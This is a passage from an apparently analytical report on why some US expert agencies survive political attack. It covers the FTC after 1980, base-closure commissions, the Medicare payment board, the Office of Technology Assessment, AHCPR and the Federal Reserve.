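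The commission may have had less power in practice than these formal powers suggest. In September 1981 it closed the children's proceeding because it doubted that it could settle the facts or find a remedy it could justify. By the time of Pertschuk's lecture that November, it had not asked either committee for permission to resume its insurance studies. One commissioner told the GAO that "the threat of congressional retribution in some form" was the reason for refusing to support a new rulemaking. But Ronald Reagan had become president in January 1981 and the political mood favoured deregulation, so the act does not explain all of this caution.

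### The legislative veto

The act also let Congress cancel any final FTC rule without the president's agreement if both chambers voted against it within 90 days of continuous session. Carter (1980), in *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 2313*, called this veto "both unwise and unconstitutional" but accepted it because the agency's "very existence" was at stake.

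By July 1982 the commission had submitted only two rules. Nobody opposed the first, which relaxed restrictions on promotional games at shops and petrol stations, but the procedure delayed it by about nine months. The second required dealers to put a sticker on each used car stating the warranty terms and any major defects they knew of. Congress vetoed it on 26 May 1982. Commissioner Bailey (1982) notes in the statement *Congressional Veto of FTC Used Car Rule* that Congress had not voted to overturn an FTC rule in the previous 68 years.

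A federal appeals court struck down the veto provision that October. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in July 1983, having just ruled in another case that Congress could not use such vetoes to bypass the president. Justice White dissented in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Consumer Energy Council* (1983), arguing that the ruling would make independent agencies a "fourth branch" outside anyone's direct control. The veto provision expired in September 1983, but the limits on children's advertising rules had no expiry date.

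### Had the committee changed its mind?

In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (1983), the political economists Barry Weingast and Mark Moran test whether the FTC acted independently or followed Congress, and they reject the view that it was a runaway agency. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* gives a shorter version of their argument. Most of the rules that Congress attacked in 1979 had begun in Congress or been prompted by it. Members were still criticizing the commission for being slow as late as 1977, before different senators took over its oversight.

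In 1976 the Senate's consumer subcommittee had 14 members with an average of 5.6 years' service. A year later it had six, averaging 1.7 years, and only two of them had served on it before. Weingast and Moran measured the senators' preferences by their ratings from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group that scores legislators from 0 to 100. These ratings alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of senators' votes on FTC matters. The ratings changed as follows between 1977 and 1979.

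| | 1977 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee average | 57 | 26 |
| Subcommittee chairman | 50 | 32 |
| Whole Senate average | 46 | 38 |

They also examined the commission's cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer law on lending and a smaller share under the old laws on price discrimination and textiles. They infer that the commission usually followed its overseers without needing public instructions. Congress kept hearings in reserve as a punishment and used them in 1979 because the commission still had many proceedings under way that the new subcommittee disliked. On this view, the attack caused much of the FTC's notoriety.

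Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of unsigned student notes, summarises a 1987 critique by Terry Moe, a theorist of agency design. Moe objected that these studies assume Congress has control and then show how that control might work, and that they neglect other institutions. The companion notes, Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, record problems with the 1983 statistics, which Weingast and Moran reworked in a 1986 reply. In *The congressional-bureaucratic system*, Weingast conceded that he had argued "an extreme view" and left open the milder possibility that Congress shares its influence with others.

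The study of cases ends in 1976, so it can't show what caused the clash of 1979. The new subcommittee still scored 57 in 1977, above the Senate average, and its score fell steeply only afterwards. Some of that fall may reflect sitting senators who changed how they voted, perhaps under the same business pressure that plays only a minor part in the theory. Changes in a Senate subcommittee also can't explain why the full House voted heavily against the FTC, even though Pertschuk recalls that the House Commerce Committee still had an unusually large core of consumer advocates.

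Even so, the committee explanation helps explain the attack in a way that visibility and party control cannot. Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress from 1977 to 1980, so no change of party preceded the attack. Pertschuk had good reason to blame lobbyists, but he agrees that the commission had lost its protectors to death, retirement and elections.

### Public attention and industry anger

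Most of the complaints that reached Congress came from businesses. In Missouri, Senator John Danforth heard them at "every Kiwanis or Rotary luncheon", where local business owners gather. One longtime ally in Congress refused to help Pertschuk on the funeral rule because the ally's campaign treasurer was a funeral director. The lawyer Ernest Gellhorn wrote in the magazine Regulation (1980) that the FTC had lost the favour of the public as well as Congress. However, Wexler's remark suggests that millions of people had no view of the agency until *60 Minutes* covered it.

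The children's proposal was therefore highly visible in Washington, while most voters paid little attention to the FTC's work. The editorial seems to have made it safer for politicians to attack the commission, as the obscurity argument would predict, but organised industries supplied the motive and the money. When a mass audience took notice, the publicity mostly helped the commission. The main source for this is Pertschuk, who had a stake in the matter, but the withdrawn amendments and Carter's veto threat also support it.

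Publicity helped some rules more than others. The funeral rule survived in a narrower form. It was easy to understand, older people wrote to Congress about it, and funeral directors were a small trade that even the US Chamber of Commerce did not support. Broadcasters, food companies and advertisers together opposed the children's advertising rule, and White House staff were uneasy about defending it.

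The used-car veto is harder to blame on public hostility to regulation. Car dealers were among the least trusted people in the country, and the rule required only a sticker. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote in a column, *The Used-Car Rule*, that 216 representatives signed on to the veto, and that 180 of them had received a total of more than $500,000 from the dealers' association over three years.

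## Military base closures and the Medicare payment board

The car dealers of 1982 had to defeat only one rule, which Congress could cancel without changing anything else. When Congress wanted to close military bases a few years later, it adopted a procedure that prevented opponents from removing individual closures. A commission produced a single list, which Congress had to accept or reject as a whole. Five lists took effect, even though the closures were well known and every town on a list knew which base it would lose. In 2010 Congress created a payment board with a similar procedure for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers older people, but the board never had any members and Congress abolished it in 2018.

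### How to close a base

Closing a surplus base saves taxpayers everywhere a little money, but it can take a major employer away from one district. In the 1960s and 1970s the Defense Department closed many bases left over from the Second World War. The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) describes how Congress stopped this in 1977 with a law that made the department complete long studies before any major closure. Opponents could then challenge the studies in court.

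Members of Congress also had reason to distrust the people who would choose the bases. *Another BRAC Now* (Smith and Preble 2018) reports that presidents and Pentagon officials sometimes threatened to close a base to make a legislator support a policy. *Failure to Launch* (Cost and Herzberg 2017) adds that by the 1980s money was short and Congress wanted to close unnecessary bases, but Democrats feared that Ronald Reagan's administration would pick bases mostly in Democratic districts. A commission let the two parties close bases without having to trust each other, and members could blame it for the result.

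The first commission, in 1988, belonged to the defence secretary. Later rounds followed a law of 1990, which GAO's *Base Realignment and Closure* (2022) sets out:

1. Congress passes a law authorising a round.
2. The Defense Department draws up a list of bases to close or realign, using published criteria and a plan of the forces it expects to need. Realigning a base means moving some of its units or functions elsewhere.
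3. An independent commission reviews the list. It can change an item if the department has departed substantially from the criteria or the force plan.
4. The president accepts or rejects the commission's whole list.
5. If the president accepts it, Congress has 45 days to reject the whole list by joint resolution. Otherwise the list becomes binding.
6. The department starts work within two years and finishes within about six.

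In 2005 the president completed the fourth step in only a week. The commission reported on 8 September, and the president approved the list and sent it to Congress on 15 September (Else and Lockwood 2006, *Military Base Closures*).

Congress could approve a list of base closures by doing nothing. It never rejected a list, which would have required either a majority in both chambers and the signature of a president who had just accepted the list, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

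The ban on amendments was the main reason the procedure succeeded in closing bases. In ordinary lawmaking, members who want to save their own bases can trade votes until hardly any base is left to close. Under this procedure, a member with a base on the list had to persuade colleagues to reject the whole list, and those whose bases were not on it had little to gain from doing so. The member could still show voters at home that they had fought the closures by speaking and voting against them.

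### What the five rounds achieved

The five rounds designated 424 bases or parts of bases for closure or realignment. On average, each round reduced the department's infrastructure by about 5 per cent, measured by replacement cost. The table shows GAO's figures for costs and the department's estimates of savings, in billions of dollars.

| Round | Department's first budget estimate | Spending by September 2020 | Estimated savings per year |
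|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 1991 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| 1993 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| 1995 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| 2005 | 18.3 | 35.9 | 4.0 |
| All rounds | 41.7 | 64.5 | 12.0 |

Part of the overrun came from the cost of cleaning up contaminated land, most of which the early estimates left out. The department does not expect to finish cleanup at the last site from the 1993 round until 2084.

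The savings are less certain than the costs. GAO considers the $12 billion figure outdated, and officials told the auditors they could not justify the resources to recalculate it. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Base Instincts* (2025), which argues for more closures, puts the figure at $13.8 billion a year after adjusting for inflation and cleanup. Even if the true savings are half the official figure, they would cover everything spent so far in about eleven years.

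Many of the places that lost bases coped fairly well. GAO's *Military Base Closures* (2005) looked at 62 affected communities and found that 69 per cent had unemployment no higher than the national average, although only 48 per cent had income growth above the national average. These figures don't show how the communities would have done if their bases had stayed open.

### Why Congress has not authorised another round

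The 2005 round damaged the case for closures. GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012) reports that its one-time cost grew from the commission's estimate of $21 billion to about $35.1 billion, largely because of construction. Earlier rounds had mostly shut bases, whereas this one concentrated on moving units, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Development Assistance for Communities Affected by Employment Changes*. The relocated units needed buildings. The department closed 24 major bases, by GAO's count, but the expected net savings over 20 years fell from $35.6 billion to $9.9 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *BRAC 2005 Net Savings Revised Downward*.

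The department asked for another round in every budget request for fiscal years 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused each time. The disagreement did not follow party lines. In 2017 Senator James Inhofe, an influential Republican, called the Trump administration's request "a bad idea", while a leading Democrat supported it (Gould 2017, *Inhofe*).

Members who wanted to refuse another round could also point to weak evidence of a surplus. The department reported in 2017 that 22 per cent of its infrastructure was surplus, but GAO found the analysis too inaccurate to give Congress a reasonable estimate. Three years later the department used a new method and found that the Navy and Marine Corps were mostly short of space. The first four rounds had taken place while the armed forces were shrinking after the Cold War, which made surplus bases harder to deny. The department has not asked for a round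 since 2017.

The local politics have not changed much. In June 2026 some House members tried to stop the Pentagon from closing military hospitals and clinics or cutting their services (Kime, 2026, *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities*). In August the Pentagon asked Congress for authority to sell property and lease it back (Bennet, 2026, *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome*). A month later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for states to compete for the next new base (Novelly, 2026, *Hegseth calls for pitch-off for America's next base*). The newest existing base opened in 1985.

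### A board to restrain Medicare

Congress had already failed to control Medicare spending with an automatic rule. A formula it enacted in 1997 cut doctors' fees whenever spending on their services grew too fast compared with the economy. In 2002 the formula cut fees by 4.8 per cent. Doctors complained, and so did patients who feared losing them. According to Cost and Herzberg, Congress responded by "temporarily" reversing the cuts while leaving the formula in place. By 2010 the postponed cuts added up to more than 20 per cent of the fees. Congress abolished the formula in 2015.

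The Affordable Care Act, President Barack Obama's 2010 health law, created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to cut Medicare spending with more judgement. Peter Orszag, Obama's budget director and a leading advocate of the board, expected experts to save money by reducing wasteful treatment. *The Independent Payment Advisory Board* (2011), a Brookings commentary by the economist Henry Aaron, compared the board to the Federal Reserve, which Congress had created because it did not trust itself with monetary policy.

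On paper, the board was strongly insulated. The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board* describes a board of 15 full-time members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. They would serve six-year terms, and the president could remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Most could not be directly involved in providing Medicare services. The board's funding would come from Medicare's trust funds, starting at $15 million a year.

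The board would have to propose cuts only when Medicare's chief actuary projected that spending per patient would grow faster than a target. The actuary would make this projection each year, using average growth over five years. Until 2017 the target was the average of general and medical inflation.

Suppose that Medicare expects to spend $600 billion. Spending per patient is growing by 4.99 per cent a year and the target is 3.32 per cent, so growth is 1.67 percentage points too high. The board must save either this excess or a cap set by law, whichever is smaller. The cap was 0.5 per cent of Medicare spending for 2015, rising to 1.5 per cent for 2018 and later years. Under the 2015 cap, the board must save 0.5 per cent of $600 billion, or $3 billion. If growth were only 0.35 points too high, the board would have to save $2.1 billion.

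The board would send its plan to Congress and the president by 15 January, and the health secretary would start carrying it out on 15 August. Congress could replace the plan only with one that saved at least as much. The board could not ration care, raise patients' charges, restrict benefits or change who was eligible, so the savings had to come mainly from payments to doctors and other providers, and to the private insurers that run Medicare health and drug plans.

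Before the law passed, the Congressional Budget Office expected the board to save $15.5 billion between 2015 and 2019, only about 0.4 per cent of Medicare's projected spending of $3.9 trillion.

The law's drafters also tried to stop later Congresses from ending the arrangement. They allowed one special resolution to discontinue it, with a prescribed title and text. A member had to introduce the resolution by 1 February 2017, and it had to become law by 15 August. It needed three-fifths of each chamber and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Even if it had passed, the automatic cuts would not have stopped until 2020.

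### Why the seats stayed empty

Neither Obama nor Donald Trump nominated anyone to the board. Hahn, Davis and Liu (2017), in *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)*, attribute this to Medicare spending never growing fast enough to trigger the requirement for a plan. The slow growth was a surprise, because when the chief actuary applied the formula to the previous 25 years, growth had been below the target in only four. As late as 2016, official projections showed the board's work beginning in 2017, but the calculation published that July moved the date to 2021.

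The trigger cannot be the whole explanation. The law also required the board to publish annual reports on health costs, whether or not Medicare had to make cuts. Cost and Herzberg note that none appeared. They add that Senate Republicans had indicated they would block any nominees, and that in 2014 the Obama administration agreed to cut the board's funding by two-thirds. They regard the refusal to appoint anyone as a veto that the law made possible.

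The veto was incomplete, though, because the health secretary had to write any required plan that the board did not produce. Empty seats would therefore have transferred the power to a single political appointee. In early 2017 the secretary was Tom Price, a Republican who had called the board a direct threat to older people's care. Democrats who had once trusted the arrangement now had their own reason to fear it. Caffrey reports in *PhRMA Takes Aim at IPAB, a Longtime Target* that a leading Democrat warned Price would be harsh on the most vulnerable.

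### From "death panel" to repeal

The board's best-known nickname dates from August 2009, when Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice-president the year before, claimed that Obama's plans would make sick and disabled people stand before a "death panel". The claim became attached to a clause in the House bill that would have paid doctors for discussing end-of-life care with patients. Congress left that clause out of the final law but did include the board, a panel of unelected experts with power over Medicare.

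*Technocratic Dreams, Political Realities* (Oberlander, 2017) recounts how Republicans in Congress then called the board the real death panel. Senator Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, introduced a Four Rationers Repeal Act. The ban on rationing did not end the accusation, perhaps because people could imagine doctors turning Medicare patients away after a fee cut. McDonough (2017), who defended the board, conceded that it was among the law's most reviled sections.

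In autumn 2009, a federal panel of medical experts recommended against routine mammograms for women under 50. The outcry that followed suggested how the public might receive the Medicare payment board's advice. In response, the health secretary assured the public that the panel did not set policy. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that new laws and regulations soon required the opposite of what the panel had advised.

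Health businesses had a more direct reason to object. Drug companies campaigned against the board, and more than 500 organisations, including the American Medical Association, called for its repeal. AARP, the main lobby for older Americans, told Congress that it had not supported creating the board, but it did not ask for repeal. A repeal bill in the House had 235 co-sponsors from both parties. A doctor sued over a feared fee cut, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the cut depended on events that might never happen.

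Congress repealed the board in a budget deal on 9 February 2018. Spatz, writing in Health Affairs, called the repeal a rare case of the two parties agreeing on something they disliked about the health law. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that repeal would increase Medicare spending by $17.5 billion between 2022 and 2027.

According to the obscurity argument, politicians attack an agency after it makes a decision that imposes losses. The Medicare board had not made any decisions, so its opponents were reacting to what they thought it would do. The base closure commissions did make such decisions, and Congress let them stand.

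### Four possible explanations

The two bodies differed in several ways that could explain this.

| | Base closure commission | Medicare payment board |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Temporary; authority expired in 2006 | Permanent |
| Who stood to lose | Districts with a base on the list | Health providers and insurers everywhere; older voters feared for their care |
| Political origin | Democratic Congress, Republican president | Democratic Congress, Democratic president |
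| What Congress could do | Reject the list and keep every base | Replace the cuts with others at least as large |
| What happened | Five lists took effect; no round since 2005 | No members and no plans; repealed in 2018 |

Cost and Herzberg mainly emphasize who would lose. Base closures hurt a minority of districts, so most members could accept them safely. Cuts to Medicare payments would hurt doctors and hospitals in every district, and every member would hear from them.

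The 2005 round supports this explanation. In May 2004, when any base might still be on the list, the House voted 259 to 162 to delay the round until 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*. The round went ahead on schedule. After the list came out in 2005, most members knew their own bases were safe, and Congress let the list take effect. The comparison is imperfect because delaying a round is a milder step than rejecting a finished list, and rejection would have needed the president's agreement or a two-thirds majority. Still, the commission was temporary on both occasions, so its short life can't explain the change.

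Party differences only partly explain what happened to the board. Cost and Herzberg, of the free-market Mercatus Center, argue that the board favoured the Democrats' version of Medicare because it could adjust payments within the existing programme but could not consider the Republican idea of giving patients a fixed sum to buy insurance. Republicans therefore had little reason to help it succeed. But in 2017 Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, introduced two of the measures against the board, and Republicans left repeal out of their main health bill even though they controlled both Congress and the White House.

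The formula for doctors' fees is a third case. A Republican Congress and a Democratic president enacted it, and later Congresses could override it by ordinary legislation. It still failed, because it kept producing cuts that angered doctors and patients across the country. Support from both parties and the power to override are evidently not enough to keep a formula in place when its losses are widespread and return every year.

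The base closure commissions also benefited from being temporary. A member of Congress had to endure each list only once, and by the time people in the district were angriest, there was no permanent commission to abolish. The Medicare board, by contrast, could have demanded new cuts every year that spending grew too fast. But being temporary is also a weakness, because opponents of base closures can refuse to authorise another round without having to repeal anything.

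Proposals from the base closure commission and the Medicare board both took effect unless Congress acted, and the president could veto what Congress did. But Congress could reject a base closure list and keep the existing bases, whereas it could only replace the Medicare cuts with others. Oberlander writes that some Democrats who had voted for the health law disliked giving up this much control, and Spatz thinks the same objection contributed to the board's repeal.

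The special rules meant to make the Medicare board hard to remove did little to protect it and mostly gave its opponents another reason to remove it. In 2013, 2015 and 2017, the House used a simple vote on its rules to set aside the restrictive procedures for its own business. The Congressional Research Service had warned in 2013 that members might end the whole process through a clause in a spending bill, and Congress eventually repealed the board in a budget law, after the official deadline had passed.

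An unelected body can therefore make painful decisions publicly if it is temporary and politicians keep one public vote on the result. That vote lets members of Congress from the losing districts show that they fought the decision, while the majority lets it stand. This arrangement probably works only when most members have nothing to lose by the time they vote, which was true of base closures but would not have been true of Medicare cuts.

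## Two little-known expert bodies attacked in 1995

In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress closed one expert body and nearly closed another. Few voters had heard of either, whereas the Medicare payment board was well known enough to have a nickname. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress closed, advised it on science and had no power over anyone. The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR), which survived, paid for studies of medical treatments and published advice that doctors were free to ignore.

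### An office designed to be neutral

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because Congress depended on the president's departments for technical knowledge. In the debate, one member complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. OTA's job was to identify early the good and bad effects a technology might have. Over 23 years it produced about 750 assessments and shorter papers.

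The office's founders tried hard to keep party politics out. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set its policies. The board appointed the director for up to six years but could dismiss the director early. Ordinary members of Congress could not order a study, because requests had to come through committee leaders, the board or the director. The office also could not recommend one policy over others. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, explains that it had to set out several options and the likely consequences of each.

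The budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995, roughly 1 per cent of what Congress spent on itself. For the last decade the law capped the permanent staff at 143.

### The case for closing it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 and promised smaller government, starting with Congress. Their leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion legislative budget, and closing OTA would provide about a ninth of the cut. Senator Connie Mack and Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittees in charge of this budget, argued that the Congressional Research Service, the National Academy of Sciences and Congress's auditor, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), already did the same work. Packard conceded to the House that "OTA has done a good job."

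Other critics complained that the office was slow. A big study took 18 months to two years, and Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said some reports came out after Congress had written the legislation they were meant to inform.

OTA had also faced older accusations of bias. In the 1980s it cast doubt on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the staff of trying to discredit the plan, and Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on it "pernicious and distorted". The missile report seems to be the kind of visible, politically damaging finding that the obscurity argument requires, and it probably lost the office some Republican support. But the closure seems unlikely to have been a delayed punishment for it, since the dispute began a decade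 earlier and OTA's budget did not peak in real terms until 1992.

### The votes of 1995

OTA's defenders nearly won. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican on its board, proposed cutting its budget to $15 million and moving it into the Library of Congress. On 21 June the House adopted this plan by 228 to 201 as a change to a Democratic amendment, then rejected the changed amendment by 214 to 213. Democrats accused the Republican leaders of ignoring two members who were still trying to vote, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter report *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). The leaders agreed to repeat the vote. The Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows that the House then backed the plan by 220 to 204, although Packard had just told members that the Speaker strongly opposed it.

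On 20 July the Senate voted 54 to 45 against a similar rescue, even though the Republicans Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens had helped to propose it. A week later, negotiators from the two chambers dropped OTA from the final bill. Each chamber then had to accept or reject the whole legislative branch budget, and few members would reject it over one small office. The kind of all-or-nothing vote that protected lists of base closures thus worked against OTA. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) predicted that President Clinton would avoid a fight over how Congress ran its own business. Clinton vetoed the bill on 3 October, objecting that Congress should not settle its own budget before everyone else's, but signed an equivalent one in November. OTA had already closed on 29 September 1995, according to a notice from the Office of Technology Assessment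 (1996).

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so the agency still legally exists. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to revive it, but the final spending law left out the money.

### Nobody outside to defend it

In February 1995 the magazine Congressional Quarterly predicted the outcome: "OTA has no large, protective constituency, so it's an easy kill" (quoted in AIP's *On the Edge*, 1995). Bimber (1998) came to much the same conclusion afterwards in *The Death of an Agency*, arguing that the new majority wanted to look frugal, but powerful interests stood behind most of the programmes it might have cut. In Bimber's account, it chose OTA because the office had a tiny budget, little political visibility and no constituency.

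A majority that has promised savings has to find something to cut. If it cuts a farm subsidy, the loss is concentrated on farmers, who will organise against it, and their representatives will lose votes at the next election. Good technical advice benefits everyone a little by slightly improving laws, but voters can't tell which laws it improved. A harmless agency that provides such advice may therefore have no particular group that would miss it.

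In Congress, 220 representatives and 45 senators voted to save OTA, but it lacked people outside Congress who could make a member regret voting the other way. Its neutrality seems to have made this worse. According to Leary, supporters thought the new committee chairs hardly knew the office, because it avoided taking sides and had little contact with most members. John Gibbons, who had directed it for 14 years, said, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Carpenter's theory of reputation would also predict trouble for an office admired mainly by specialists.

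The American Folklife Center, a Library of Congress collection with about 12 staff, was at least as obscure as OTA, but it had someone who would call a member of Congress. In the House debate of 22 June, just after the vote on OTA, members considered taking $1.165 million from the center. John Spratt of South Carolina admitted that he had once voted against it without knowing what it was. He returned to his office to find a constituent who chaired the center's board on the telephone, and had been "a believer" ever since. Even Packard said that the center should stay.

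### What Congress built in its place

Within a few years Congress was asking for technology assessments again. In 2001 it told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial, which produced a report on using biometrics at the border. GAO published 16 assessments between 2002 and early 2020. In 2019 Congress directed GAO to set up a separate science and technology team, which started with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140.

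GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) counts 32 assessments and 53 two-page explainers from this team, as well as more than 90 consultations for Congress in 2024 alone. The team compiled over 70 policy options when Congress debated the CHIPS Act's subsidies for semiconductor makers, according to Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023). OTA issued about 50 publications a year, but many were short papers, so the totals are only loosely comparable. Congress evidently still wanted the function, which it gradually rebuilt inside a larger body after years without much of it.

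Being part of GAO gives the technology team some protection but also exposes it to attacks on GAO, which has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget law. The National Taxpayers Union's *Cutting Congress's Watchdog Would Be a Costly Mistake* reports that a 2025 House spending bill proposed cutting GAO's budget from $812 million to $415 million. That cut did not become law, but in May 2026 a House committee proposed another, of 25 per cent. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, describes a Senate draft from November that would instead raise the budget to $860 million. The technology team was not involved in the dispute but would presumably have shared in the cuts. It has relied on instructions in committee reports on spending bills. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act* (2026), a proposed bill, would require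 GAO by law to keep the team.

### A guideline on back pain

AHCPR had enemies who stood to lose from its work. Congress created it in 1989, inside the health department, with little opposition. It paid research teams to find out which common treatments worked and convened expert panels to write guidelines for doctors based on such evidence.

In December 1994 the agency published a guideline on acute low back pain. The panel found little evidence for surgery as a first treatment and advised doctors and patients to try other things first, according to The Incidental Economist's *The strange tale of back pain and AHCPR*. The guideline was not binding, and GAO told Congress in 1995 that primary care doctors did not widely use the agency's earliest guidelines. But spine surgeons and the companies that sold them implants stood to lose business if doctors or insurers acted on this one.

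The North American Spine Society, an association of back surgeons, set out to end the agency's funding, according to The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*, which quotes a 2003 history of the affair from the journal Health Affairs. Slides from the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute describe how a surgeon on the society's board founded a Center for Patient Advocacy, which wanted to eliminate AHCPR and curb the FDA. Sofamor Danek, an implant maker, sought a court injunction to block the guidelines.

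A House bill for 1996 then gave the agency no money. Professional societies lobbied intensely on its behalf and the Senate restored its funding, but with a 25 per cent cut. AHCPR stopped writing guidelines and could not start new projects for years. The sequence of events is not in much doubt, but much of this account comes from health researchers, who were not neutral. Deyo, Psaty and colleagues (1997), in *The messenger under attack*, presented such episodes as special interests intimidating scientists, but the surgeons' association disagreed with the panel on scientific as well as financial grounds.

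In 1978 a hostile newspaper editorial helped the advertisers fighting the FTC by showing legislators that they could safely join in. The surgeons did not need such publicity. Few voters would ever know how their representative had treated a health research agency, so a member who helped the surgeons risked almost nothing. A group that bears a concentrated cost can therefore prompt an attack without publicity, as long as it can reach the right legislators.

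The two bodies came out of 1995 as follows.

| | Office of Technology Assessment | Agency for Health Care Policy and Research |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Little known to the public | Known mainly to doctors and researchers |
| Who bore the cost of its work | No obvious group in 1995 | Spine surgeons and implant makers |
| What shielded it | A bipartisan board, but no money of its own | Very little, as part of a department |
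| Existence | Closed, though its law remains | Survived |
| Powers | Lost all its functions | Gave up guidelines and lost a quarter of its budget |
| Independence | Ended with the office | Weaker, since it dropped the work that had angered surgeons |

AHCPR later recovered its budget by becoming less threatening and gaining allies. Managed Care (1999) reported that insurers and other health businesses told Congress they valued its research. According to *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003), Congress renewed the agency in 1999 with overwhelming support. Congress also dropped "policy" from its name, making it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). By 2002 its budget was $299 million. The agency did not resume writing its own treatment guidelines.

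### The successor agency in 2025 and 2026

AHRQ's later troubles resemble OTA's more than its own in 1995. In March 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would merge the agency into a new Office of Strategy, as part of a plan to dismiss 10,000 people across the health department. AHRQ's workforce fell from 298 to 103 by December 2025, the steepest fall among 17 health agencies in Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked*. The scale of the wider plan suggests a general cut more than revenge for a particular study. In its 2027 budget request, the administration called much of AHRQ's research wasteful or duplicative, which was also the complaint against OTA, but it also accused the agency of promoting "radical gender ideology".

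The Republican-controlled Congress refused the merger and gave AHRQ $345 million for 2026, but the agency spent hardly any of it. *What is Happening at AHRQ?* (2026), by FABBS, a federation of behavioural science associations, reports that the agency released no funds between September 2025 and March 2026. By late July it had spent less than $15 million on grants, according to CBS News' *Trump administration has quietly throttled an agency*. The expert panel on preventive medicine that AHRQ supports, whose mammogram advice caused the outcry of 2009, had not met for a year.

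On 15 July 2026 about 150 researchers received letters ending their grants. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Cuts Off Health Care Research Grants Without Warning* found that the letters gave no specific reasons. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) and other senators demanded that the health secretary reverse the cancellations. A lawsuit by medical researchers was still before a federal court in Maryland in August. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a decision of 7 October, found that the department had broken the law by withholding the agency's 2025 money.

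AHRQ therefore had many defenders inside and outside Congress. They won it a budget but could not make the department spend the money. Formally, though, the agency still exists and keeps its powers.

### Was 1995 too unusual to count?

Obscurity may still protect agencies in ordinary years. The year 1995 was exceptional because Republicans had just won the House for the first time in forty years and had promised to abolish parts of the government. OTA had lasted more than two decades before that. AHCPR's history also gives this explanation some support. The agency survived in 1993 when three groups of eye specialists attacked its research on cataract surgery, but back surgeons did far more damage two years later, when the new majority was looking for programmes to cut. However, the guideline and the new majority arrived within weeks of each other, so nobody can say how much harm either would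 have done alone.

Lewis's finding that the risk of abolition jumps when one party takes full control from the other applies more directly to OTA than to AHCPR. A Democrat was still president in 1995, but OTA belonged to Congress, so for OTA the change of control was effectively complete. AHCPR belonged to the executive branch and survived. Explaining the outcomes by turnover also concedes much to the partisan view. Control of Congress changes often, so a protection that fails when it changes is of little use to a body meant to last for decades.

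Many obscure bodies survived 1995, so obscurity did not doom an agency. But most prominent agencies survived too, so the survival of the obscure ones is no evidence that obscurity helped them. Bimber counts OTA's closure among only a few successes for a majority that had made abolishing agencies a priority, and attributes the low number to opposition from powerful constituencies. This suggests that having supporters mattered more than being overlooked. A fair test would compare how often the majority attacked little-known and well-known bodies of similar size and function, but there were too few closures for that comparison to settle much.

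These cases seem consistent with a narrower claim, that obscurity protects a body until somebody goes looking for things to cut. The British review of 2010 suggests the same. The evidence is also limited because neither body had much insulation. OTA had to ask Congress for money every year, and AHCPR was part of a department. A majority looking for savings gains nothing by closing an agency that funds itself, so a little-known body with its own income might have gone untouched in 1995.

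## The Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, funds itself but is highly visible. Its interest rate decisions affect mortgage costs and hiring, and they regularly lead the news. It has angered large numbers of people several times since Congress created it in 1913, yet it has gained powers and kept most of its independence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court left the Fed's protections in place on the same day it let presidents dismiss the heads of most other agencies at will.

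Being a central bank can't fully explain the Federal Reserve's survival, because the United States has closed two others. Congress let the charter of the First Bank of the United States expire in 1811. In 1832 it voted to renew the Second Bank's charter, but President Andrew Jackson, who could appoint only five of the bank's 25 directors, vetoed the bill and then easily won re-election. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which retells this history, the Supreme Court judged that the Second Bank's independence was "its downfall". After the Second Bank closed, the country went through almost 80 years of financial panics before Congress created another central bank.

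### Terms, money and regional banks

Seven governors lead the Fed. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for 14-year terms, staggered so that one ends every two years. The president can remove a governor only "for cause", which the law does not define. The governors set interest rates together with five of the 12 regional reserve bank presidents. Commercial banks own the regional banks, whose boards choose their presidents with the governors' approval.

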